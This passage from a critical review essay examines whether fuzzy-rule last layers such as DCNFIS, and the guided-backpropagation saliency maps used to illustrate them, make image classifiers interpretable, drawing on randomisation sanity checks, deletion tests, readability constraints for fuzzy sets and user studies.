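It gives the same probabilities as before for every image. The same steps would turn the last layer of an ordinary trained ResNet into one rule per class without further training. Only the difference between the centres matters, so the centres for feature 1 could also be "about 101.5" and "about 103", with new constants. Someone reading such rules would probably learn nothing about the network that they could not already learn from the weights.

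So the second conclusion seems right to the extent that a rule format is no evidence of interpretability. But some translations can still be more informative than others. A reader can learn something from a rule with three conditions on named quantities that they would not learn from an equivalent list of weights, just as a graph can be clearer than a table of the same numbers.

Supporters of fuzzy layers can reply more specifically that a region with a centre is easier to inspect than a set of weights. Yeganejou and colleagues treat each rule as a fuzzy region of the feature space, so people can look up the images near its centre. They can't do this with a weight of 0.5, because it has no location in that space.

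Mantas and colleagues give an example of this kind of reading, using a network with two hidden units that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. It classified 80.2% of the test cases correctly. They treat each unit's weights as a prototype, a typical patient of one class. The diabetes prototype has high glucose, a high body mass index and a family history of the disease, and the one for no diabetes has low age and high insulin. They call this knowledge intuitively correct, though high insulin is not an obvious sign of good health. The prototypes are much easier to follow than a list of weights, but the network is tiny and its inputs already have names.

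For DCNFIS, the reply works only if the images of a class lie near the centre of its rule, and the formula does not ensure this. In the two-rule example, an image of class 1 with *x*₁ = 1 is exactly at the printed centre of its rule for that feature. Training still pushes *x*₁ below 1, because this lowers the score of rule 2 more than that of rule 1. As long as the widths match, the push continues in the same direction however far the feature has moved, and weakens only as the network becomes more certain. Penalising the distance between each image and the centre of its rule would keep the images closer, but might reduce accuracy. The penalty would also determine which of the many equivalent centres to print for the rule.

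## Do the rules and their pictures reflect what the network computes?

A complete list of the rules in DCNFIS, with every centre, width, weight and constant, would be enough to calculate the network's probabilities from an image's features. The list would therefore describe the last layer exactly, but it would not show how the convolutional base computed those features.

A rule can be accurate and still leave out almost everything a reader wants to know. If feature 1 from a convolutional base were 1 for every ankle boot and 0 for everything else, the rule "IF feature 1 is about 1 THEN the class is ankle boot" would be exactly right, but it would reveal nothing about how the network recognises boots.

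Real bases don't go quite that far, but they do much of the sorting. Yeganejou and colleagues plotted the Fashion-MNIST images in two dimensions, first from the raw pixels and then from the features of a trained base. In the first plot, shirts, coats, dresses, pullovers and T-shirts were mixed together, the three kinds of shoe overlapped heavily, and only trousers and bags stood apart. In the second plot, before any rules had been applied, the classes were much better separated.

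The base also does nearly all the arithmetic. With 512 features and ten classes, the rule layer needs fewer than 50,000 additions and multiplications, whereas a small convolutional layer that applies 16 filters of 3 × 3 to 16 maps of 28 × 28 values needs 1.8 million multiplications. When Yeganejou and colleagues counted the operations in their Fashion-MNIST network with and without the fuzzy layer, the software showed no difference.

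They try to fill this gap with pictures. For each rule, they show the medoid of its images and a saliency map of that medoid, made by guided backpropagation. Because this method is separate from the rules, the maps' accuracy must be tested separately, even if the rules are exact.

### The case studies on Fashion-MNIST

Yeganejou and colleagues picked 18 of the roughly 1,140 training images that their network misclassified. They compared each image's saliency map with the maps of two medoids, one from the labelled class and one from the predicted class. They judged by eye that the image's map looked more like that of the predicted class. For example, the network took a long-sleeved top for a pullover, and the top's map resembled that of the pullover medoid. They consider this evidence that the medoid maps capture how the network decides.

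The photographs alone would probably have given the same result. A long-sleeved top looks like a pullover, which is presumably why the network confused them. Any method that traces a garment's outline would draw similar maps for the two, even if it ignored the network. The ten correctly classified images shown for contrast, one from each class, have the same problem. A typical boot has an outline like that of the boot medoid, so their maps should be similar too. A better test would use all 1,140 errors and check whether the maps match the predicted class more often than plain outlines do.

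The medoid of the predicted class may also be the wrong one to use in this comparison, because the linear term can make the network predict a different class from that of the rule that fires most strongly. This is most likely when the decision is close, as it often is for misclassified images. Yeganejou and colleagues do not report how often it happens. One pass through the training images would be enough to count these cases, though the count would depend on which of the many equivalent centres training happened to produce.

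The 32 sleeveless tops described earlier are evidence that the pictures do not reflect what the network computes. The medoid of the class of T-shirts and tops has sleeves, yet the network classified 97% of the sleeveless tops correctly, about the same as its 96% for the whole class. The picture meant to explain the class therefore does not show what the network uses to recognise sleeveless tops. Medoids from an ordinary network would probably have the same problem.

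Yeganejou and colleagues also cite two criteria from Hendricks and others: an explanation should refer to the content of the particular image and should distinguish between classes. They point to the ten medoid maps as evidence of the second. The maps do look different, but they come from ten different photographs, so they would differ even if they did not depend on the class. Testing whether they distinguish between classes would require maps for two classes drawn from the same photograph.

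None of these case studies includes maps from an ordinary network for comparison. The maps may well be informative, but without that comparison we can't tell whether the fuzzy rules are the reason.

### The garment that appeared on the shoes

The most practical case study concerns subtracting the average training image, the preprocessing step that had lowered DCNFIS's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 0.4 points. The saliency maps for the medoids of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots showed the faint shape of a top that was not in the photographs. Yeganejou and colleagues traced this shape to the average image, which looks like a long-sleeved garment because half of the ten classes are tops, coats or dresses.

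The maps gave the researchers a useful hint, but this does not show that the maps reflect what the network computes. A black background pixel has the value 0. If the average at that position is 0.3, subtracting it gives the network an input of −0.3. The garment was thus already in the input, as a negative image around the shoe. A method that only redrew the input would show the garment whether or not the network used it. An ordinary network with the same preprocessing would receive the same input, so its maps would probably show the garment too. The researchers could also have found it without a network, by displaying a preprocessed photograph.

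The pattern of errors gives further reason for doubt. Yeganejou and colleagues print the errors on the 60,000 training images with and without the subtraction. Grouped by the true class, they are:

| True class | Errors with subtraction | Errors without | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 623 | 355 | 268 |
| Pullover | 399 | 191 | 208 |
| T-shirt or top | 329 | 241 | 88 |
| Coat | 167 | 112 | 55 |
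| Dress | 125 | 74 | 51 |
| Sandal, sneaker or ankle boot | 220 | 161 | 59 |
| Trousers or bag | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| All | 1,889 | 1,142 | 747 |

The garment appeared on the maps of the shoes, but shoes account for only 59 of the 747 errors that went away, so those maps do not explain why the network became more accurate. Most of the improvement was in shirts and pullovers. The subtraction may have made those harder to tell apart in some other way, and part of the difference may be due to chance in training.

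### What happens to the maps when the weights are random

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of whether a saliency map depends on the network. They drew a map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and drew the map again. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting with the last and working back towards the image. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

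Maps made from ordinary gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of the last convolutional layer that raise the score of a class. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers were random. This held for every network tested, including a small convolutional one trained on Fashion-MNIST. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or completely random.

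In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise each image's label. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class. Someone who saw only those maps could easily think that the network had learned to recognise digits.

The researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. They found that the edge detector's pictures looked strikingly like guided backpropagation maps, and they warn that people who see highlighted edges may read an explanation into them. The warning could apply to the finding that DCNFIS recognises an ankle boot by its heel and upper surface, because an edge detector would probably highlight both too.

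### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, by Nie, Zhang and Patel, gives a mathematical reason for this. It proves that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

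A small example shows how this happens. Take an image patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0) and eight filters that point in evenly spaced directions. Four respond to the patch: (0.92, 0.38), (0.92, −0.38), (0.38, 0.92) and (0.38, −0.92). The other four point away from it, so their ReLUs block the signal. Suppose the signals coming back to the four active filters are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by its signal and adds the results, giving (0, −1.08), which does not resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative signals and gives (1.3, −0.54), which points roughly towards the patch.

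With many more filters, the deviations cancel out and only the direction of the patch remains. This happens at every position, so the patches together form the image. This works because each filter covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues found that a convolutional layer with 64 filters redrew an image better than a layer of 70,000 units each connected to every pixel.

With trained filters, guided backpropagation redraws only part of the image, because the filters respond only to patches that contain patterns they have learned, such as edges. But the choice of class still has little influence on the map. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that a network called VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also drew maps for two randomly chosen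 classes for each of 10,000 photographs, and the two maps differed much less with guided backpropagation than with ordinary gradients.

In an experiment close to the situation in DCNFIS, they kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and gave random weights to the dense layers that follow. The guided backpropagation map was nearly the same as with the fully trained network. DCNFIS replaces those dense layers with rules, so if its maps behave the same way, random rules would produce almost the same pictures of heels and sleeves as the trained rules do.

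None of these networks had a fuzzy classifier, and a rule does affect which signals are positive when they reach the base, so the effect may be weaker in DCNFIS. An easy test would be to keep the trained base, randomise the rules' centres, widths and weights, and redraw the medoid maps.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later argued that the task can distort the results of such tests. On tasks they designed to avoid this, guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients did equally well.

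Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that two kinds of test gave conflicting results for guided backpropagation. The method does badly in tests that randomise the network's weights. In the other test, they covered the parts of an image that each map marked as important with patches from a blurred copy, then measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat three gradient-based methods in this test, which used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three modern networks.

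The first of their two reasons for the conflict is that noise improves scores on randomisation tests. Two maps of pure static have nothing in common, so a method that produced only static would score very well. Ordinary gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

The second reason is that random weights in the later layers leave much of the network's behaviour intact. If the base does not respond to the grass in a photograph, no later classifier can use it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark whether the later weights are trained or random. Strong signals from the base also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted sum. In networks such as ResNet, shortcuts also carry signals past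 the randomised layers, so the class scores may hardly change.

The point about shortcuts does not apply to the rules in DCNFIS, because every signal has to pass through them to reach the output. The other point does, and it suggests that the maps may show only which parts of a photograph the base responds to, not why the boot rule scored higher than the sneaker rule. Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect a map at all, but they object to using it to rank the methods that pass.

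Zheng, Sang and Xu reach a similar view from theory in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025). They extend the proof about redrawing the image to other methods, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition. Yeganejou's thesis compared guided backpropagation with methods of these two kinds, so switching to one of them might not help. Zheng and colleagues argue that the maps show the information from the image that the network uses, rather than how much each pixel matters. This would explain why the maps change little under randomisation but still do well in tests that cover the marked parts of the image.

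Researchers still use the randomisation test, with mixed results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, randomising only the classifier produced maps whose correlation with the originals was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. *FedXCrop* concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map comes from the structure of the image rather than from what the classifier learned.

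The result can also depend on how one measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an explanation built into the network itself. After randomisation, the map was still very similar to the original by one common measure (0.96), but only 11% of the patches originally ranked in the top tenth were still there, about what chance would produce. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the paths that signals take back through the network as well as the finished maps. The paths in trained and randomised networks differed even when the maps looked alike, so similar maps can come from different calculations.

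### Deletion and insertion tests

Yeganejou and colleagues chose guided backpropagation partly because it had the best RISE score. RISE is a saliency method whose inventors introduced two tests, deletion and insertion. The deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with those the saliency map marks as most important, and records the network's confidence at each step. A better map makes the confidence fall faster. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map should make the confidence rise quickly.

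The good score agrees with what Binder and colleagues found when they covered parts of images. But it is weak evidence that the maps explain the rules, especially for Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothes on a black background. If the test blacks out the deleted pixels, deleting them in the order given by a map that merely traces a boot will erase the boot first and lower the network's confidence. Yeganejou and colleagues don't report the scores or how they filled in the deleted pixels.

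Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the filling can change the result a great deal. They tested seven saliency methods on breast scans, using a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. The table shows the average confidence during deletion for two of the methods and for a random order, where lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Patches replaced with black | Patches hidden from the network |
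|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even the better method was hardly better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues think the network fails simply because black patches make the scans so unlike the training images. When they instead hid the patches from the network altogether, both methods were clearly better than random. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to stronger networks.

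They also averaged the maps for all classes to make maps that do not depend on a particular class. This worsened the deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for another method, gradient attention rollout. Both averaged maps still beat the random order, which scored 0.512. A map can therefore do fairly well in a deletion test by finding the important object, without showing why the network preferred one class to another. Guided backpropagation could get its good score this way, since its maps are nearly the same for every class.

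Different tests can also disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a network can recognise a boot from either its heel or its upper. A map that marks only the heel passes a test of whether the marked part is enough to recognise the boot. It fails a test of whether that part is necessary, because the network can still recognise the boot from its upper. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests and a third, which checks whether a map predicts changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the right test depends on what an explanation is supposed to establish. The medoid maps are supposed to establish why one rule beat the others, so the test should measure the difference between the scores of two classes instead of the confidence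 in one.

A mathematical guarantee does not ensure that a map is faithful to the network either. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compared several versions of relevance propagation on VGG-16. All of them divide up the network's output without gaining or losing any of it, yet their maps differed in faithfulness and in how much they depended on the class.

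Even an imperfect test is more informative when it covers many images. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 images, replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a blurred version. Yeganejou and colleagues judged 18 misclassified images by eye and left a formal evaluation of their explanations to future work.

### Changing the features and the image

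A fuzzy layer also allows a more direct test, in which we change a feature and recalculate the output. In the two-rule example, an image with features (1, 2) belongs to class 1 with a probability of 0.73. If the second feature falls to 1, the scores become 0.5 and −2, and the probability rises to 0.92. This calculation needs only the rules, and its result must match the network's output.

The calculation can help decide which of several hundred conditions to show a reader. One could replace each feature in turn with its average over the training images and list the features whose replacement changes the probability most. This would avoid the problem with Xi's ranking by membership, which can put a condition first even if it barely distinguishes the classes. But changing one feature at a time may produce combinations of features that the base would never output.

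The effect of deleting a condition depends on how the rule is written. In an earlier example, a curve centred at 1 with a linear weight of 4 was equivalent to a curve centred at 3 with no linear weight and a constant larger by 8. Both versions give a score of 8 when the feature is 3. Deleting everything in the rule that refers to the feature changes the score to 0 in the first version but leaves it at 8 in the second. Changing the feature from 3 to 1 instead gives 4 in both. A test of the network should therefore change feature values and leave the rules unchanged.

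Learning what the base does requires changing the image. Yeganejou and colleagues conclude from their saliency maps that the network ignores sleeve length when it recognises a dress, and that long sleeves count against a T-shirt. If they are right, adding long sleeves to pictures of dresses should hardly affect the dress rule's score, and adding them to pictures of T-shirts should lower the T-shirt rule's score. The features that change would also show which conditions respond to sleeves, which neither the printed rules nor the maps show.

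## Can people understand the rules?

A rule can describe the last step of a network exactly and still be too long or too vague for anyone to follow. Some fuzzy-logic researchers have sharply criticized the assumption, often made by supporters of fuzzy systems, that rules are easy to read. The editorial of a *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011) warned against the belief, common "even in part of the fuzzy community", that these systems are interpretable regardless of their design. It argued that a person should be able to check and understand every element of the system, and that a fuzzy system that fails this standard may become a black box.

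### The "myth of interpretability"

Hüllermeier's *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?* (2015) has a section titled "The myth of interpretability". Hüllermeier, a computer scientist who knows both fields well, thinks many authors equate "fuzzy" with "linguistic" and "linguistic" with "interpretable". But neither always holds, because a fuzzy set is a curve that no word need describe, and a statement in words can be obscure, such as "IF Feature 1 is A1". He argues that to prove a model is interpretable, researchers would have to present one learned from data and inspect it carefully, which they almost never do. Some calculate an interpretability score instead, but he doubts that such scores are as objective as they look.

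He also questions whether rules are easier to understand than formulas. Doctors need models they can interpret, yet he says rule models are almost absent from medicine. Doctors commonly use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They like it because each weight has a clear meaning, such as how much smoking raises the probability of lung cancer.

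This comparison applies directly to fuzzy layers, because the ordinary last layer of a convolutional network is a logistic regression with several classes. A fuzzy layer therefore replaces a kind of model that doctors already find readable. In a medical model, however, each weight belongs to something named, such as smoking or age. A convolutional network's features have no names, so neither kind of last layer is readable in the way a medical model is. The fuzzy layer's parameters also have a less definite meaning, at least in DCNFIS, where a rule's centre and linear weight can shift together without changing any answer.

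Even if a person can understand one rule, an accurate model usually needs many, and Hüllermeier asks who could digest hundreds of them. He adds that decision trees, which people call readable, have the same weakness, because accurate ones often have hundreds of nodes. In *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017), he attributes the large number of rules to the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers only a small region of the possible inputs, so the number of rules grows almost exponentially with the number of input variables. Deep neural networks handle many inputs better because they build complicated patterns from simpler ones, layer by layer.

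This objection applies only partly to a fuzzy layer in a convolutional network. The convolutional base builds up the patterns, so the classifier needs only one rule per class. But the base has no rules, and the classifier's rules are very long. On ImageNet, each of the thousand rules in DCNFIS has 2,048 conditions. At three seconds per condition, someone would need 1.7 hours to read the IF part of one rule and about 1,700 hours to read all of them. Even a network with 512 features and ten classes would take more than four hours. No one could meet the 2011 editorial's requirement to check every element of such a system.

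### Curves without words

Hüllermeier also argues that fuzzy sets fitted to data match the meaning of a word "at best by chance", because the training data are a random sample and the curves are therefore partly random too. For example, he points out that we speak of young, middle-aged and old people, but the ages in a population don't form three separate clusters, so there is no reason to expect a clustering program to find those three groups. Training also adjusts the curves to reduce errors, regardless of how this affects their meaning.

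In *Performance and Interpretability in Fuzzy Logic Systems*, Pekaslan, Chen and colleagues show how this happens in ANFIS. They predicted a value in an erratic series from the nine values before it. At the start, all nine inputs shared seven evenly spaced fuzzy sets, with names from "further left" to "further right". Training adjusts the sets separately for each input, so the original seven could become as many as 63. "Medium" might then mean something different for each input, even though all nine come from the same series.

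Pekaslan and colleagues compared ANFIS with ADONiS, a system that does not change the seven sets or the rules. ADONiS estimates the noise in recent readings and treats each new reading as a bell curve that is wider when there is more noise. With rules made from clean data, ANFIS was clearly more accurate on clean test data, and the two were about equally accurate with a little noise. With heavy noise, ADONiS was much more accurate. Keeping the original sets therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least when noise is the main difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that their seven names were arbitrary, and they did not ask anyone to read the rules.

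Even a well-chosen word may tell a reader little. In Hüllermeier's example, which uses a well-known dataset of iris measurements, only a botanist who knows irises can tell what "petal length is medium" means, but anyone with a ruler can check whether a petal is between 3.5 and 5.1 centimetres long. He considers the interval easier to understand, even though its sharp limits may seem unnatural.

Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, similarly think that fuzzy classifiers have had little success outside their own field partly because users don't always know fuzzy logic and the fuzzy sets can be hard to interpret. They convert fuzzy rules into ordinary ones with sharp limits, and use the complexity of the resulting rules to compare fuzzy classifiers. Suppose "cool" and "warm" cross at 21 °C, and a controller follows whichever rule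 fires more strongly. Then "the room is warm" means "the room is above 21 °C". With several conditions the boundary is harder to describe, because a good fit on one condition can make up for a poor fit on another.

Using an interval instead of a word would make a convolutional network's rules more precise but hardly more informative, because readers cannot measure feature 1 the way they can measure a petal.

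### From author to reader

Hüllermeier thinks that fuzzy systems got their reputation for being understandable from models that people wrote themselves. One such model, from the textile industry, uses three inputs and eight rules to predict how strongly a dye colours polyester. One rule is that a high temperature with a low concentration of dye gives a medium colour. The expert who wrote these rules understands them because they express what the expert already thought. When a computer learns the rules, they may not match anything a person had in mind, and the person becomes, in Hüllermeier's words, a "consumer" of the model instead of its "producer".

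In a mixed approach, an expert writes the rules and training only adjusts the curves. The textile researchers did this successfully. This approach isn't available for the usual kind of fuzzy layer, because the features an expert would write rules about don't exist until the network has been trained.

Hüllermeier calls his article a position paper and admits that it is subjective. It shows that people have taken the interpretability of fuzzy systems for granted, but it contains no experiments with readers, so it does not show that every fuzzy system lacks interpretability. He accepts that fuzzy logic can help to build interpretable models. He also distinguishes understanding a whole model from understanding one prediction, and the latter may be a more realistic aim for a fuzzy layer. Someone who wants to know why a network classified one photograph as a sneaker does not need to read the rules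 for the other 999 classes in full.

### Can a single rule explain an answer?

Mendel and Bonissone (2021), in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, object even to this more modest use of the rules. They argue that an IF-THEN rule cannot validly explain a fuzzy system's output, because several rules contribute to it. They propose weaker wording for the explanation.

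In the fan controller, rule 1 gives 80% for a warm, humid room, but the fan runs at 65% because rule 2 also affects the speed. In everyday reasoning, by contrast, a rule's THEN part follows whenever its IF part is true. The explanation "The fan runs at 65% because the room is warm and humid" therefore credits one rule with a result that depends on both. It would be safer to say that warm, humid rooms tend to go with high fan speeds, which links the conditions to the output without specifying a number.

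This matters most for image networks that average their rules, as when Xi and Panoutsos's rules for 0 and 9 together produce a 4. In DCNFIS each class has its own rule, and with hundreds of features one rule usually outweighs the others by a wide margin, so naming that rule is less misleading.

Even in DCNFIS, one rule's conditions alone don't determine the predicted class. In the earlier two-rule example, rule 1 has its centres at (1, 1) and rule 2 at (3, 2). Images with features (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally far from the centre of rule 1, which fires at 0.37 for both. But the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.996 for the first image and 0.38 for the second, so it puts the second in class 2. The difference comes mostly from rule 2, which fits the second image far better.

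An explanation of one answer should therefore show at least two rules, the winner and the runner-up, and the conditions that most separate them. This is much less to read than a thousand rules, but it may still be too much if the difference comes from hundreds of conditions that each favour the winner only slightly.

### Rules for making readable rules

Researchers who want fuzzy systems to be readable have proposed many constraints. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, agree with the critics that using fuzzy logic does not make a model interpretable. They say that when researchers turned to learning rules from data in the 1990s, the rules became very complicated and few people paid attention to readability. They consider a fuzzy set interpretable if it covers roughly the same things as the idea its name brings to mind. For example, a set called "tall" should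 contain the people the reader would call tall.

Some of the constraints concern the shape of a single curve. It should reach 1 somewhere, so that at least one value is a perfect example. It should have no jumps, and it should not dip between two values that both belong to the set. Other constraints concern the sets for one input taken together:

- **Number.** Three to five sets are usually convenient. Psychological studies of memory suggest nine at most.
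- **Distinctness.** Two sets with different names should not overlap too much.
- **Coverage.** Every possible value should belong to at least one set to a reasonable degree, often 0.5.
- **Order.** The curves should follow the order of their names, so "medium" must lie between "low" and "high".
- **Special values.** Values with a meaning of their own, such as the freezing point of water, should be perfect examples of some set.

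Distinctness and coverage conflict, because sets that are far apart leave gaps. A common solution is a strong fuzzy partition, in which the memberships of every value add up to 1. "Cool" might fall steadily from 1 at 16 °C to 0 at 26 °C while "warm" rises from 0 to 1, so a room at 21 °C is both cool and warm to degree 0.5. According to the survey *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), strong fuzzy partitions satisfy many of the constraints at once.

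Alonso and colleagues also want a small number of short rules, with only a few firing for the same input. For every input, at least one rule should fire at or above a minimum strength, usually 0.5. Otherwise, the system gives an answer that none of its rules adequately supports.

The bell curves in DCNFIS have an acceptable shape, but its rule base for ImageNet is far from the other recommendations:

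| | Recommended | DCNFIS on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy sets per input | Three to five, nine at most | 1,000 |
| Conditions per rule | Few | 2,048 |
| Rules | Few | 1,000 |
| Rules that fire for one image | As few as possible | All, though most very weakly |
| Strength of the strongest rule | Usually at least 0.5 | No minimum |

The last recommendation would be very hard to meet with so many conditions. For a rule with 2,048 conditions to fire at 0.5, an image would have to meet the conditions to an average degree of 0.9997. The recommendation suits systems with a few inputs. A designer of a fuzzy layer would need a different way to check that a rule fits an image.

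Meeting all the constraints would still not prove that people understand the rules. Alonso and colleagues say that researchers disagree about some of the constraints and that judgements of interpretability depend on the reader's knowledge and experience. Most interpretability scores count rules, conditions or curves. Few assess meaning, which is harder to define.

### Keeping the curves apart during training

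A recent system builds one of these constraints into the training of ANFIS. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, call it X-ANFIS. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Least squares finds the best constants for the THEN parts.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the centres and widths of the curves to reduce the error.
3. A further step moves the centres so that neighbouring curves come closer to a target distance from each other.

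The distance between two curves with centres *c*₁ and *c*₂ and widths *w*₁ and *w*₂ is

√((*c*₁ − *c*₂)² + (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²).

The researchers aimed for a distance of 0.4 to 0.5, with every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They handled readability in a separate step because the usual alternative, adding a penalty to the error when curves overlap, worked badly in their tests. They tried 500 penalty weights on each dataset, and curves that were far enough apart usually came with a large loss of accuracy.

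They also replaced the bell curve with the Cauchy curve, 1/(1 + ((*x* − *c*)/*w*)²), which falls more slowly far from its centre. Narrow curves are easier to keep apart, but training with narrow bell curves could fail. On power plant data, an ordinary ANFIS with 30 rules did well when its bell curves started with a width of 0.25, but failed completely when they started at 0.0625. With Cauchy curves, it did equally well at both widths.

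Khaled and colleagues tested X-ANFIS with five rules on nine datasets, such as measurements of concrete and counts of rented bicycles. The average distance between neighbouring curves was 0.50 on all nine, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 for ordinary ANFIS. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. R² fell by no more than 0.02 on seven datasets and rose from 0.95 to 0.98 on another, but it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 on the dataset of aircraft wing noise.

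This is encouraging, but an average distance of 0.50 does not guarantee that the sets could be called "low", "medium" and "high". Five centres between 0 and 1 have four gaps, which add up to at most 1, so the average gap is at most 0.25. If the centres stayed in that range, as the researchers intended, much of the distance must have come from differences in width. With gaps of 0.25, neighbouring widths would have to differ by about 0.43 to reach 0.50. By this measure, a narrow curve inside a very wide one counts as distinct. But a Cauchy curve with its centre at 0.5 and a width of 0.5 gives every value between 0 and 1 a membership of at least 0.5, so it excludes very little and would be hard to name.

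Khaled and colleagues did not test X-ANFIS on images or on features from a convolutional network. Xi and Panoutsos used such features, but with milder limits. They restricted the number of rules and features, and Xi's thesis also restricted the widths of the curves. These limits keep the rule base fairly small, but they do not stop two curves from lying almost on top of each other. DCNFIS has no comparable limits.

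Adding the third step of X-ANFIS to DCNFIS would probably not be enough. With 50 rules, Khaled and colleagues had to choose between leaving gaps and giving up sensible meanings, because so many distinct curves do not fit into one range. DCNFIS has one curve per class for each feature, so a hundred per feature on CIFAR-100. It might work better to give each feature three fixed sets that all the rules share. Since the convolutional base trains together with the rules, it could adapt its features to these sets. "Feature 1 is high" would then mean the same in every rule, although the reader would still not know what feature 1 is.

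### What happens when people use rules

A few studies have tested whether people understand rules of various kinds. The closest to fuzzy layers is *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, which Fernández, Gámez and colleagues presented at a conference on fuzzy systems in 2024. They recruited 26 people through the mailing lists of fuzzy-logic societies. Twenty had a doctorate and the other six a master's degree.

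The participants judged the answers of a fuzzy decision tree, whose branches amount to fuzzy rules. The tree sorted beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength, using expert-defined fuzzy sets such as "amber" and "brown". For each beer, participants saw its measurements, a picture of the tree with the degrees of membership, and an explanation in words. A typical explanation was that a beer was a stout because it was brown or black and had low or standard strength. Half the participants also read which of these properties were usual for the style and which were not. Everyone then said whether the tree's answer was correct, incorrect or doubtful.

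Each person judged four beers. Converted from percentages into people, and with both groups combined, the results were:

| The tree's answer | Judged correct | Doubtful | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, with low confidence | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 16 | 6 | 4 |

When the tree was wrong, participants accepted its answer in 62% of 52 judgements and rejected it in only 7. When the tree's confidence was low, they judged its answer incorrect equally often whether it was right or wrong. Even so, 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information was useful for the task.

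Fernández and colleagues conclude that telling people which properties were usual helps them find errors. People who read this information rejected 5 of the 26 wrong answers they saw, and the others rejected 2. A difference of three answers could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report no significance test. People with the extra information also took longer, averaging 82 seconds on the last task compared with 29 for the others.

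The participants may have understood the rules and still missed the errors, because someone can follow exactly how a tree reached its answer without knowing enough about beer to see that it is wrong. The study also had no comparison group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped people or made them too trusting. But the conditions were unusually favourable, with only three inputs, all with familiar names, and readers who were experts in fuzzy logic. If these readers missed most errors, we shouldn't assume that a fuzzy layer's rules will help ordinary users catch an image network's errors.

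Rule-based explanations can also persuade people without improving their decisions. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared them with example-based explanations for a system that advised on managing diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow its advice even when the advice was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than giving no explanation. These findings are relevant to DCNFIS because it combines the two, explaining each rule with an example image.

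### Rules compared with weights

A fuzzy last layer uses a set of rules in place of an ordinary layer's weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared how well people use these two forms of explanation, though not for images or fuzzy rules. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. After training, they approximated each network with a list of weights and with a decision tree, whose rules had sharp cutoffs.

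In the main study, 340 participants completed 27,600 trials with the weights, the rules or a mixture of both. In some trials they predicted the network's answer, and in others they changed one attribute to get a different answer. Neither form of explanation was better overall. Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were further from linear. With either form, changing the answer was harder than predicting it.

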